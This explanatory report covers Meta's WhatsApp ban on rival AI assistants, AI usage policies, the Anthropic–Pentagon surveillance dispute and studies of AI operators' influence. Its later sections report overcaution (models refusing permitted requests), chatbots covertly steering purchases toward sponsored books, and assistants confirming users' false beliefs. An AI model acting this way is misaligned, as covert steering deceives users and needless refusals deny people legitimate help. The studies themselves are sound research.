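Businesses connect to WhatsApp through an interface that lets an airline, for example, answer passengers' questions. Meta opened it to businesses of all sizes in May 2022, according to *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, Schrepel's 2026 analysis of the European Commission's decision. AI companies then used it to offer complete assistants that people could message like any other contact. Luzia arrived in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2024, and Perplexity in April 2025. From November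 2024, Meta did not charge for the assistants' replies to users.

On October 15, 2025, Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's interface to ban AI providers if AI was the "primary rather than incidental or ancillary functionality" they offered (PPC Land, *EU accuses Meta of using fees to keep AI rivals off WhatsApp*, 2026). An airline could keep its customer service chatbot, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT. The ban applied to newcomers immediately and to existing assistants from January 15, 2026. After that, Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant left on WhatsApp in most of Europe.

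Italy was the exception, because its competition authority was already investigating how prominently WhatsApp displayed Meta AI. The authority widened the case in November and ordered Meta in December to suspend the new terms, according to the Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025). Brazil's authority ordered similar measures in January. The European Commission opened its own case on December 4 and told Meta on February 9, 2026, that it might order the company to restore access during the investigation.

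On March 4, Meta replaced the ban with a fee of between €0.0490 and €0.1323 per message, depending on the recipient's country. Suppose that someone receives ten replies a day, or 300 a month. The AI company would then owe Meta:

300 × €0.0490 = €14.70 a month in the cheapest country

300 × €0.1323 = €39.69 a month in the most expensive

A company that gives its assistant away would struggle to earn enough from each user to cover Meta's fee. The European Commission's competition chief likewise called the fee economically unsustainable for competitors in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026). Meta then offered a month of free access from May 13 while the two sides talked.

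On June 9, 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to let the assistants back onto WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that had applied before October 15, 2025. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, it risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover and daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

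The European Commission had used this emergency power only once since gaining it in 2004. *Reaching tipping point* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Hausfeld, suggests that the Commission relied on ordinary competition law here because of urgency, instead of the Digital Markets Act, which it used against Google. Almost eight months still passed between Meta's change of terms and the order.

### Meta's arguments and the Commission's answers

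Meta originally justified the ban by saying it had built the interface for companies to talk to their customers, not to distribute AI assistants, according to Digital Watch's *Meta changes WhatsApp terms to block third-party AI assistants*. The European Commission answered that Meta had developed the interface for outside businesses and that the old terms placed no limit on AI assistants. Meta had let these assistants operate for two and a half years.

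Meta also said that chatbots "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support", in a statement quoted in Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). The full decision, published on October 20, 2026, rejects this justification, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The argument is less convincing because Meta was later willing to carry the same messages for a fee. But a fee could pay for extra capacity or discourage waste, so the strain may have been real.

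Meta's best legal argument was that nobody needs WhatsApp to reach an AI assistant. People can use app stores, websites and devices instead, a spokesperson told Law360 (*EU Moves To Block Meta's WhatsApp Restriction On AI Rivals*). Under *Bronner*, a 1998 judgment of the EU's highest court, a dominant company has to share its infrastructure only under strict conditions, including that rivals have no substitute for it. ChatGPT could hardly have met that condition, because it reached hundreds of millions of people without WhatsApp.

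The European Commission avoided the *Bronner* test by relying on *Android Auto*, a 2025 judgment about Google's software for cars. The court held that infrastructure need not be indispensable if its owner built it for others to use. The Commission then only had to show that Meta's conduct was not fair competition and could exclude rivals. Schrepel found no other citation of *Android Auto* in 676 Commission decisions, so the reasoning is largely untested.

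Dominant companies often argue that a duty to share discourages investment. The European Commission replied that Meta had already decided to invest and to open the interface, so it could not raise this objection afterward. That is a good answer for WhatsApp, but other companies that expect to lose the right to close an interface may never open one, or may write restrictions into their terms from the start.

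The last dispute is about price. Meta complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a product for free at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it, according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). The European Commission treated the March fee as equivalent to a ban but did not say what fee would be lawful. Schrepel compared 108 decisions and judgments on access to dominant companies' products and found no earlier Commission order under this law that set the price at zero.

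Meta's complaint has since become stronger. On October 1, 2026, it resumed charging all businesses for these replies, according to its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026). But the order requires Meta to give AI assistants in Europe the old terms, including free replies. If Meta applies both the policy and the order as written, a florist will pay for the kind of reply that OpenAI can send for free. A fee that covered Meta's costs and applied to every business, including Meta's own assistant, would be easier to defend than either no fee or the one Meta chose in March.

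All the findings against Meta are provisional, and Meta has said it will appeal. A court could suspend the order. In 2001, the EU's General Court (then called the Court of First Instance) suspended a European Commission order requiring the data company IMS Health to license its system to competitors.

### Usage policies as private rules

Meta's ban on AI assistants restricted what companies could do with its product. AI providers' usage policies similarly restrict what anyone may ask an AI system to do. Some of these rules repeat the law, such as the ban on producing child sexual abuse material, but others forbid things that are legal.

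Providers enforce their policies by training the model to refuse certain requests, running filters that block requests or answers, and suspending accounts. If a bank builds its chatbot on another company's model, the provider's policies also limit what the bank's customers can ask, even if those customers have never seen them.

Anthropic's rules on politics show how much such a policy can cover. Until September 2025, its policy broadly prohibited campaigning and lobbying content. A tenants' group that asked Claude to help it lobby the city council for lower rents could have broken the contract by doing something ordinary in a democracy. Anthropic then narrowed the rule to uses that deceive people, disrupt elections or target particular voters. This gave citizens more freedom, but they had no vote on either version.

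A provider can also loosen a rule that protects people who are not its customers. In January 2024, OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons. The Intercept noticed the change and reported it. Large customers such as governments can negotiate their own terms, but ordinary users must accept the published ones.

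A written policy is an imperfect guide to what an AI system will do. In October 2025 OpenAI published a policy that prohibited tailored medical or legal advice unless a licensed professional was involved. Posts on social media claimed that ChatGPT would no longer discuss health, but OpenAI said ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed. A model may also refuse requests that the policy allows, because training it to refuse dangerous requests has made it too cautious about similar ones. Researchers therefore have to test the system as well as read the policy to find out what it will answer.

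A company can reasonably decline to help with some legal activities, just as a newspaper does not have to print every letter. People who dislike one provider's rules can also try another provider with different rules. They have less choice if the leading providers all refuse the same request. Someone who wants help with an unpopular campaign might then find that no good AI system will provide it, even though no legislature has banned the campaign.

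### When operators need to change the rules

If a provider discovers that criminals are using its model to clone voices and defraud pensioners, it should be able to ban this the same day. Waiting 30 days would help only the criminals, and it would make no sense to ask for their consent. New laws and new products also force changes. For example, a contract written for a chatbot that answers questions may not cover an agent that spends its user's money. If every user stayed on the terms they originally accepted, a large service would have to follow dozens of contracts at once.

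These reasons justify some changes much better than others. A ban on voice fraud protects people and loses its value if it comes late. A clause that lets the operator train on old chats mainly benefits the operator, and nobody is harmed if it applies only to people who agree. A real emergency usually calls for a narrow rule. If chatbots were overloading WhatsApp, Meta could have limited how many messages each business sent per minute, without banning AI assistants as a category.

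### Exit and bad publicity

Operators have to consider how many users a change will drive away. Suppose that each user is worth v to the operator per year, that the change adds g per user, and that a share q of users leave. The operator gains as long as:

(1 − q)(v + g) > v, or q < g ÷ (v + g)

If a user is worth €30 a year to an operator and a change to the terms adds €1.50, the operator makes more money unless more than 1.50 ÷ 31.50, or about 4.8 per cent, of users leave. That threshold is harder to reach than it may sound, because almost one user in 20 would have to notice the change, dislike it enough to act, and find an alternative. The calculation leaves out damage to the operator's reputation, which may also put off new users.

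WeTransfer's customers could have switched quickly, because sending a file through another service takes a few minutes and the recipient doesn't need an account. Leaving WhatsApp is harder, since a person's friends have to move too. In January 2021 WhatsApp told users to accept a new privacy policy by February 8 or lose access. Millions of people installed rival apps, and Telegram reported 25 million new users in three days. WhatsApp postponed the deadline to May and later dropped its plan to restrict the accounts of people who refused. But it kept the policy, and its number of users grew from about 2 billion to 3 billion over the next few years.

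The protest against WhatsApp's change won better treatment for people who refused it, but did not stop the change or weaken WhatsApp for long. Leaving can also come too late, because someone who closes an account after a company has trained a model on their posts can prevent further use of their data but cannot remove what the model has already learned.

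## Who sets the limits on government use of AI for surveillance

Governments can negotiate their own terms with AI providers, so a private contract may limit how a state uses AI on its citizens. In early 2026, a dispute over such limits began between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

### Two restrictions and an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and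 had no technical way to enforce the terms.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

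Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon formalised the label in early March under two laws.

Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full sanctions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone, at least ten times the value of the agreement. A company that refuses a government's demand may therefore risk losing far more than the contract.

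### The disagreement over purchased data

An AI company and the government could both oppose mass surveillance and still disagree about what it includes. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. But US agencies consider it legal to buy Americans' data without a warrant, and AI lets them analyse all of that data.

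Suppose the Pentagon bought a year of location records for every phone in Chicago and asked Claude which owners had attended protests. The Pentagon could call this lawful analysis of commercial data, while Anthropic could call it mass surveillance. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon's view would prevail unless a court ruled the analysis illegal or Congress banned it.

Anthropic argued that AI had changed surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could fix this unintended collection, but they would make the legal problem worse, because they can extract more information from the same legally purchased data.

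### OpenAI's agreement

ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. On February 28, OpenAI published what it called the relevant language. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", much like the clause Anthropic had rejected, but requires intelligence work to comply with a list of existing laws and directives. It also bars the Pentagon from using the system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information".

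Critics quickly noticed that the phrase "private information" did not rule out the use of personal data bought from brokers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On March 2 OpenAI announced two more sentences. The first bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this forbids deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with bought personal data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the episode had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

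### What each wording would forbid

The table applies each wording to four possible uses. The answers are interpretations of the published text, and a court might interpret it differently.

| Use | "All lawful uses" | Anthropic's restriction | OpenAI, February 28 | OpenAI, March 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating foreign officials' messages | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Searching a whole city's purchased phone locations for protesters | Allowed, if buying the data is legal | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
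| Tracking one American with purchased data | Allowed, if buying the data is legal | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| Analysing foreign data that happens to include many Americans | Allowed within existing rules | Unclear | Allowed within existing rules | Probably allowed |

In one respect OpenAI's March wording is stricter than Anthropic's. It covers the surveillance of a single person, whereas Anthropic prohibited only "mass" surveillance.

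Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* warns that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could also dramatically undercut the ban. The digital rights group EFF objects to "deliberate" because agencies often rely on data they collect incidentally or buy. If an analyst gave the system a foreign database that also covered 100,000 Americans, the Pentagon could say it had not set out to monitor them.

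The first March sentence also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which could mean that the ban only repeats what the law already requires. But the second sentence contains a promise not to track Americans with purchased data. Agencies maintain that buying data is legal, which suggests that this promise goes further than the law.

OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to today's surveillance laws even if those laws later change, but the published text does not clearly do this. It gives the issue date of a directive on autonomous weapons, but it identifies the surveillance laws only by the year Congress passed them, and Congress has amended them many times since. The text also cites an executive order, which a president can rewrite without Congress. If a court took "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of use, a new order could widen what the contract allows. Anthropic's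 restriction did not refer to the law, so a new order would not have changed it.

OpenAI also says it will not permit high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores. But the contract bars the system only from making decisions that existing rules require a human to make. An official could probably still use the system to score people's loyalty and then choose whom to investigate.

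OpenAI is in a better position than Anthropic was to enforce its terms. Its models run only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI operates and can update, and OpenAI employees with security clearances work alongside the government. Rules that someone checks may protect people better than stricter rules that can't be checked. But those employees could not freely tell the public about a classified violation. OpenAI could end the contract, though the sanctions on Anthropic give any supplier a reason to hesitate.

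OpenAI also says the Pentagon agreed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use OpenAI's services unless they sign a new agreement. That assurance is in the announcement but not in the two sentences of contract language published with it.

### The ruling in California

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, 2026, because the label rested on two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the sanctions before her were illegal.

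The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was also negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government stopped relying on his warning. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models, whose workings are just as hard to inspect. But it still argued that a future version might contain hidden sabotage, and that it could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press.

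Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. She also found that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before acting. The law at issue in her court concerns adversaries who might secretly sabotage military systems, and she did not think it covered a supplier that argued openly about a contract.

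The government's behaviour supported her view. Three days before calling Anthropic a national security threat, Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also cited news reports that the NSA began using a newer Anthropic model in April.

The decision limited what a government may do to a company that refuses its terms. It did not give AI companies a right to set limits on the military. Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, and Amodei had offered to help it switch to another. She did not decide whether the surveillance Anthropic feared would be lawful.

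### The opposite ruling in Washington

The second case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On September 25, 2026, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude presented a security risk. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. The majority said that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the risks.

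The two courts interpreted the same events differently. Lin thought the government was retaliating against speech, while the majority in Washington thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion, whereas Lin found that it had received no proper warning.

If a model refuses legitimate tasks, that is a good reason to change suppliers, but it does not by itself make the model's maker a security threat. Judge Lin examined one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government argued that just ending its own contracts would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules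 appeared to cover subcontractors too.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, disagreeing with the majority about the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, her colleagues had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust might be enough to justify the label, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. Every language model is somewhat unpredictable, so the case for singling out Anthropic depends mostly on trust.

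Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. Lin rejected the ban covering the whole federal government and Hegseth's order to contractors, but the label upheld in Washington still bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work on those systems.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although the legislative history points to different threats. Former defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic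 theologians have also urged the court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

The request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Those cases are some evidence for this prediction, but they do not show how many similar requests failed.

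### Companies, officials and legislatures

The government's main argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Joel Thayer, quoted in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business. He objects to one that becomes part of military systems and keeps "a private veto over lawful operations".

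The Pentagon also wanted to know in advance what it could do. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A commander should not have to wait for a supplier's permission during a battle. This is a strong objection to case-by-case approval, but a weaker one to a fixed ban on mass surveillance, because the Pentagon would know about the ban before signing a contract.

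One company's refusal also does little to stop the government if its competitors will do the work. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from. The objection would be stronger if every leading AI company imposed the same limit, because together they could block something that elected officials had approved.

Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It argues that the law has not caught up with AI, so lawful uses include some that legislators never considered, such as the bulk analysis of purchased data. But even if the law has a gap, it does not follow that a company should fill it. Anthropic can rewrite its restrictions without asking the public, and a government that dislikes them can look for a supplier with fewer restrictions.

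Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, welcomed the March changes to the company's contract but said the world should not have to depend on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*. Company policy and agency discretion share a weakness in that citizens do not vote on either and may not know how officials apply them.

That is a reason for legislatures to set the limit. A law could bind every agency, whichever company supplied its AI, and let people sue if an agency broke it. But someone the Pentagon tracked in breach of its contract with OpenAI probably could not enforce the contract, because they never signed it.

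The government's argument that elected officials should set the limits also supports having Congress set them. If Congress banned the bulk analysis of Americans' purchased data, "all lawful uses" would no longer include it, and Anthropic would have much less need for its own restriction.

Congress moves slowly, and a law against secret surveillance is hard to enforce if nobody outside the agency can see what the agency does. Members have proposed bills on government purchases of personal data, but federal law still does not require a warrant for those purchases. If a company drops its restriction on using its AI for surveillance before Congress acts, the agency that wants to use the data decides whether to do so.

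## How the mechanisms reinforce one another

When no law limits what operators do with their systems, the power they gain in one way can help them gain more in another. For example, a company whose assistant comes preinstalled on phones collects more conversations, which it can use to improve the assistant. This creates a feedback loop, because phone makers are more likely to preinstall a better assistant.

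How much a loop matters depends on how much of the effect survives each trip around it. Suppose that an operator gains 10 per cent more data, which improves its assistant enough to bring in another 1 per cent. If every trip returns a tenth of the previous gain, the total is:

10% + 1% + 0.1% + … = 10% ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 11%

If each trip around the loop returned nine tenths of the previous gain, an initial 10 per cent gain would grow to a total of 10% ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 100 per cent. If each trip returned more than it started with, the gain would keep growing until something outside the loop stopped it. One very weak link can make a whole loop harmless, so each link needs its own evidence.

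### Data, better service and lock-in

The loop that affects the most people runs through personal data. In the table, "measured" means studies have tested the link, and "plausible" means it has only indirect evidence or a precedent. A link with neither would be "speculative".

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Using an assistant gives its operator data about the user | Measured |
| The data makes the assistant better for that user | Measured, with mixed results |
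| The better assistant is harder to leave | Plausible |
| People who stay provide more data | Plausible |

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these links at Google DeepMind, which builds such assistants. In the study, 992 people discussed relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the model seemed more than personalisation did. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice, but the effects differed between the two personalised versions.

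So habit may do more than an assistant's knowledge of people to keep them using it, at least at first. Five days is too short to show the effect of years of shared history. *Tailored to you* also cites a study in which people preferred answers from models trained on users' preferences to those from models without personalisation.

*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) sets out a theory of how an AI assistant's memory could lock users in. Someone who switches has to teach a new assistant their preferences from scratch. If they have told the old one about their marriage or an illness, leaving may also feel like a personal loss. The theory predicts that these obstacles to switching would concentrate the market, but less so if people had a right to take their history with them.

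Surveys suggest lock-in is still weak. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43 per cent used different assistants for different tasks. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a smaller survey of mostly tech-savvy people, only 17.6 per cent used a single platform.

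But people who use two assistants may find it hard to leave either one. Someone who writes code with Claude and discusses their health with ChatGPT, for example, may struggle to move the health conversations. ChatGPT was also the main assistant for 58 per cent of the people in Zou's survey, so its operator still receives much of their data.

There is better evidence for a loop in China's police technology. Beraja and colleagues found that unrest led local police to buy more face recognition, which dampened later unrest, and that the companies that won the contracts produced more software. They measured all these links but did not test whether the new software made later repression more effective, though that is plausible.

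### Influence over opinion and weaker regulation

An operator could also use its influence over users to avoid regulation, and then use that freedom to gain more influence. The first step has been measured in experiments where feeds and chatbots changed political opinions, though the effect was very small when an assistant argued covertly for eight weeks.

The operator would then have to turn public opinion against regulating it. This is plausible because the operator has a motive and other industries have done something similar. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of tobacco companies, which spent decades using their money to shape government policy and public attitudes. None of the experiments described so far tested whether an operator could persuade its own users not to support regulating it. The operator might not need to persuade them, since it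 could get the same result by keeping the subject out of their feeds and summaries.

Public opinion plausibly influences law, but only loosely. Legislatures sometimes ignore what most voters want, and a company can lobby them without changing any voter's mind. A company that escapes a rule also plausibly gains influence, because it keeps whatever advantage the rule would have removed. But whether each round would make the next one easier is speculative. Google and Meta have billions of users between them, and in 2026 the European Commission still ordered both to open their products to rival assistants.

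### Why agents may serve platforms by default

Both loops would become stronger if people used AI agents instead of visiting websites themselves. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect agents to take over most of what people now do online, including browsing, buying and choosing what to read. They argue that these will by default be platform agents, which act for users but serve the company that controls them.

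Kapoor and colleagues start by distinguishing two kinds of intermediary. A representative, such as a lawyer, acts for one side, while a go-between, such as a matchmaker, deals with both and may put its own interests first. They describe today's platforms as self-interested go-betweens that also decide what the two sides can do. For example, eBay stops users from exchanging contact details through its site, which makes it harder for them to deal with each other directly.

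Platform companies have an advantage in building agents because they already have the users and can train agents on records of how those users carry out tasks. They want a return on the billions they have spent on AI models, and they want to prevent a rival's agent from taking away their users' attention and spending. If a small company builds a better agent, a platform can buy it or undercut its prices. Newcomers such as OpenAI may not be a real alternative, since they hope to become platforms too.

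Kapoor and colleagues think platform agents would increase the degree, scope and concentration of power. A traveller who likes an Airbnb flat can sometimes arrange the next stay directly with the owner. People who let an agent book for them would have fewer chances to find such alternatives or check whether the agent chose well. The agent could favour the platform's own products or those of companies that paid. It would also have years of data on its user's shopping, messages and searches, so leaving it would be harder than leaving a single website.

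Kapoor and colleagues discuss several reasons this forecast could fail. Agents might be too unreliable, other businesses might block them, or platforms might use them mainly inside their own companies. Reliability is less of a doubt than it was in 2025, now that Gemini can order someone's usual meal in the background. Blocking could even help the platforms, as when Meta shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp. People may also prefer platform agents for good reasons, such as convenience and security, but that would not reduce the company's power over its users. Kapoor and colleagues would prefer "agent advocates", which users control.

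### How well assistants can steer purchases

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether an assistant could get people to choose the products its operator wanted to sell. In two experiments in January and February 2026, 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page and others a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The software secretly picked a random fifth of the books shown as "sponsored".

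Participants then said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
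| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have given sponsored books a share of about 20 per cent. Putting them first made little difference, even in a chatbot, but their share more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. Labels and a warning lowered that share by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The results did not differ significantly between the five models.

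The chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by writing more about them, an average of 67 extra words per book, and by attaching caveats far more often to books without a sponsor. Users chose sponsored books more often in conversations where the gap in caveats was bigger. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not control which tactics the models used.

These effects are much larger than those in the political experiments, probably because few people have firm opinions about a book they have never heard of. The stakes were also low. When the researchers offered participants $1 in place of the book, only 30 to 39 per cent of each group kept it, with no significant difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues infer from this that persuasion created real interest, because persuaded participants valued their books as much as anyone else. But most people in every group preferred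 the dollar, so the experiment cannot show how easily a chatbot could steer someone choosing a mortgage. Participants also had only one session and were asked not to look up the books elsewhere.

When people learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, but barely changed among those who had used the search page. An operator could therefore lose some trust if people discovered the sponsorship, but most people who had wanted their book still kept it.

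An assistant could also steer people through the questions it asks. If a sponsored laptop has an excellent screen but is very heavy, the assistant could ask how much the buyer cares about the screen and never mention weight. An honest recommendation based on the answers could still favour the wrong laptop. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this method in a simulation where the software that makes the final recommendation is not given the sponsor's identity. An inspector who checked only the final ranking could miss this bias, although the simulation is not evidence about real shoppers.

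It is less clear that knowing more about a person makes steering them more effective. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which messages matched to people's personalities had more influence on what they would pay or donate, but they also cite the large political experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which personalisation added very little. In the book experiments, conversations with more personalised promotion ended in a sponsored choice more often, but this too was a correlation. The data loop might therefore keep people using an assistant without making them much easier to persuade.

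### How often people hand over their judgement

Operators gain another kind of influence when people ask an assistant to decide for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from December 12 to 19, 2025. They used language models to classify the conversations without reading users' messages themselves, and looked for three problems:

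- the assistant confirms false beliefs, such as a user's conviction that the government is stalking them
- the user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong
- the user lets it make personal decisions or write personal messages, and appears to follow its script

Each problem appeared in a severe form in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The most common, confirming false beliefs, did so in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases.

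The average combines subjects with very different rates. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the problems, as did about 5 per cent of those on society and culture. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

These figures measure what could go wrong, because researchers can rarely tell from a transcript whether advice conflicted with someone's values. In well under 0.1 per cent of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on a false belief or regretted an action. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote and later said the words did not sound like them. The true number is probably higher, since people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which had access to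 data that outsiders lacked but also an interest in the result.

The study also found evidence for a feedback loop that can arise without any operator planning it. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for these problems got a thumbs-up more often than average. If developers train a model on such ratings, it may learn to take over more of people's decisions. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that developers use to score answers during training. It sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score, even though its training had emphasised helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It is plausible that users' ratings affect later assistants in this way, but the effect has not been measured.

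The problems became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New models came out around then, but different people may also have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more. The data cannot show which of these caused the increase.

People can ask an assistant for advice without giving up control, and following that advice may be sensible, just as following a doctor's may be. The risk for citizens is that an operator could later change the advice that millions of people have learned to follow. Nothing in the study suggests that Anthropic did so.

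### Gradual disempowerment

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud helped write both *Who's in Charge?* and the earlier *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.), which argues that people could lose influence over their whole society without anyone planning it. The earlier paper starts from the observation that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these systems cannot work without people. For example, wages have made up about 60 per cent of US output for more than a century, so businesses have customers with money to spend.

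AI could weaken both kinds of influence by replacing people as workers, officials, artists and even companions. A company that kept humans in charge of every decision might lose to one that did not, and governments would face similar pressure from foreign rivals. Companies and governments could act reasonably at every step and still help create a society that no longer needed most people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that fixing one system may put more strain on another. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they now depend on the state for income, while the state no longer depends on their taxes. If citizens then ask the government to protect them from manipulative AI content, they also give it power over what they read. The researchers think people could eventually lose all ability to command resources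 or influence events, perhaps permanently.

"Gradual Disempowerment" supports its argument with history and economic reasoning rather than measurements of the whole process. For instance, states that live on oil revenue tend to depend less on their citizens. To find out whether the process is under way, the paper suggests tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much popular content humans still create.

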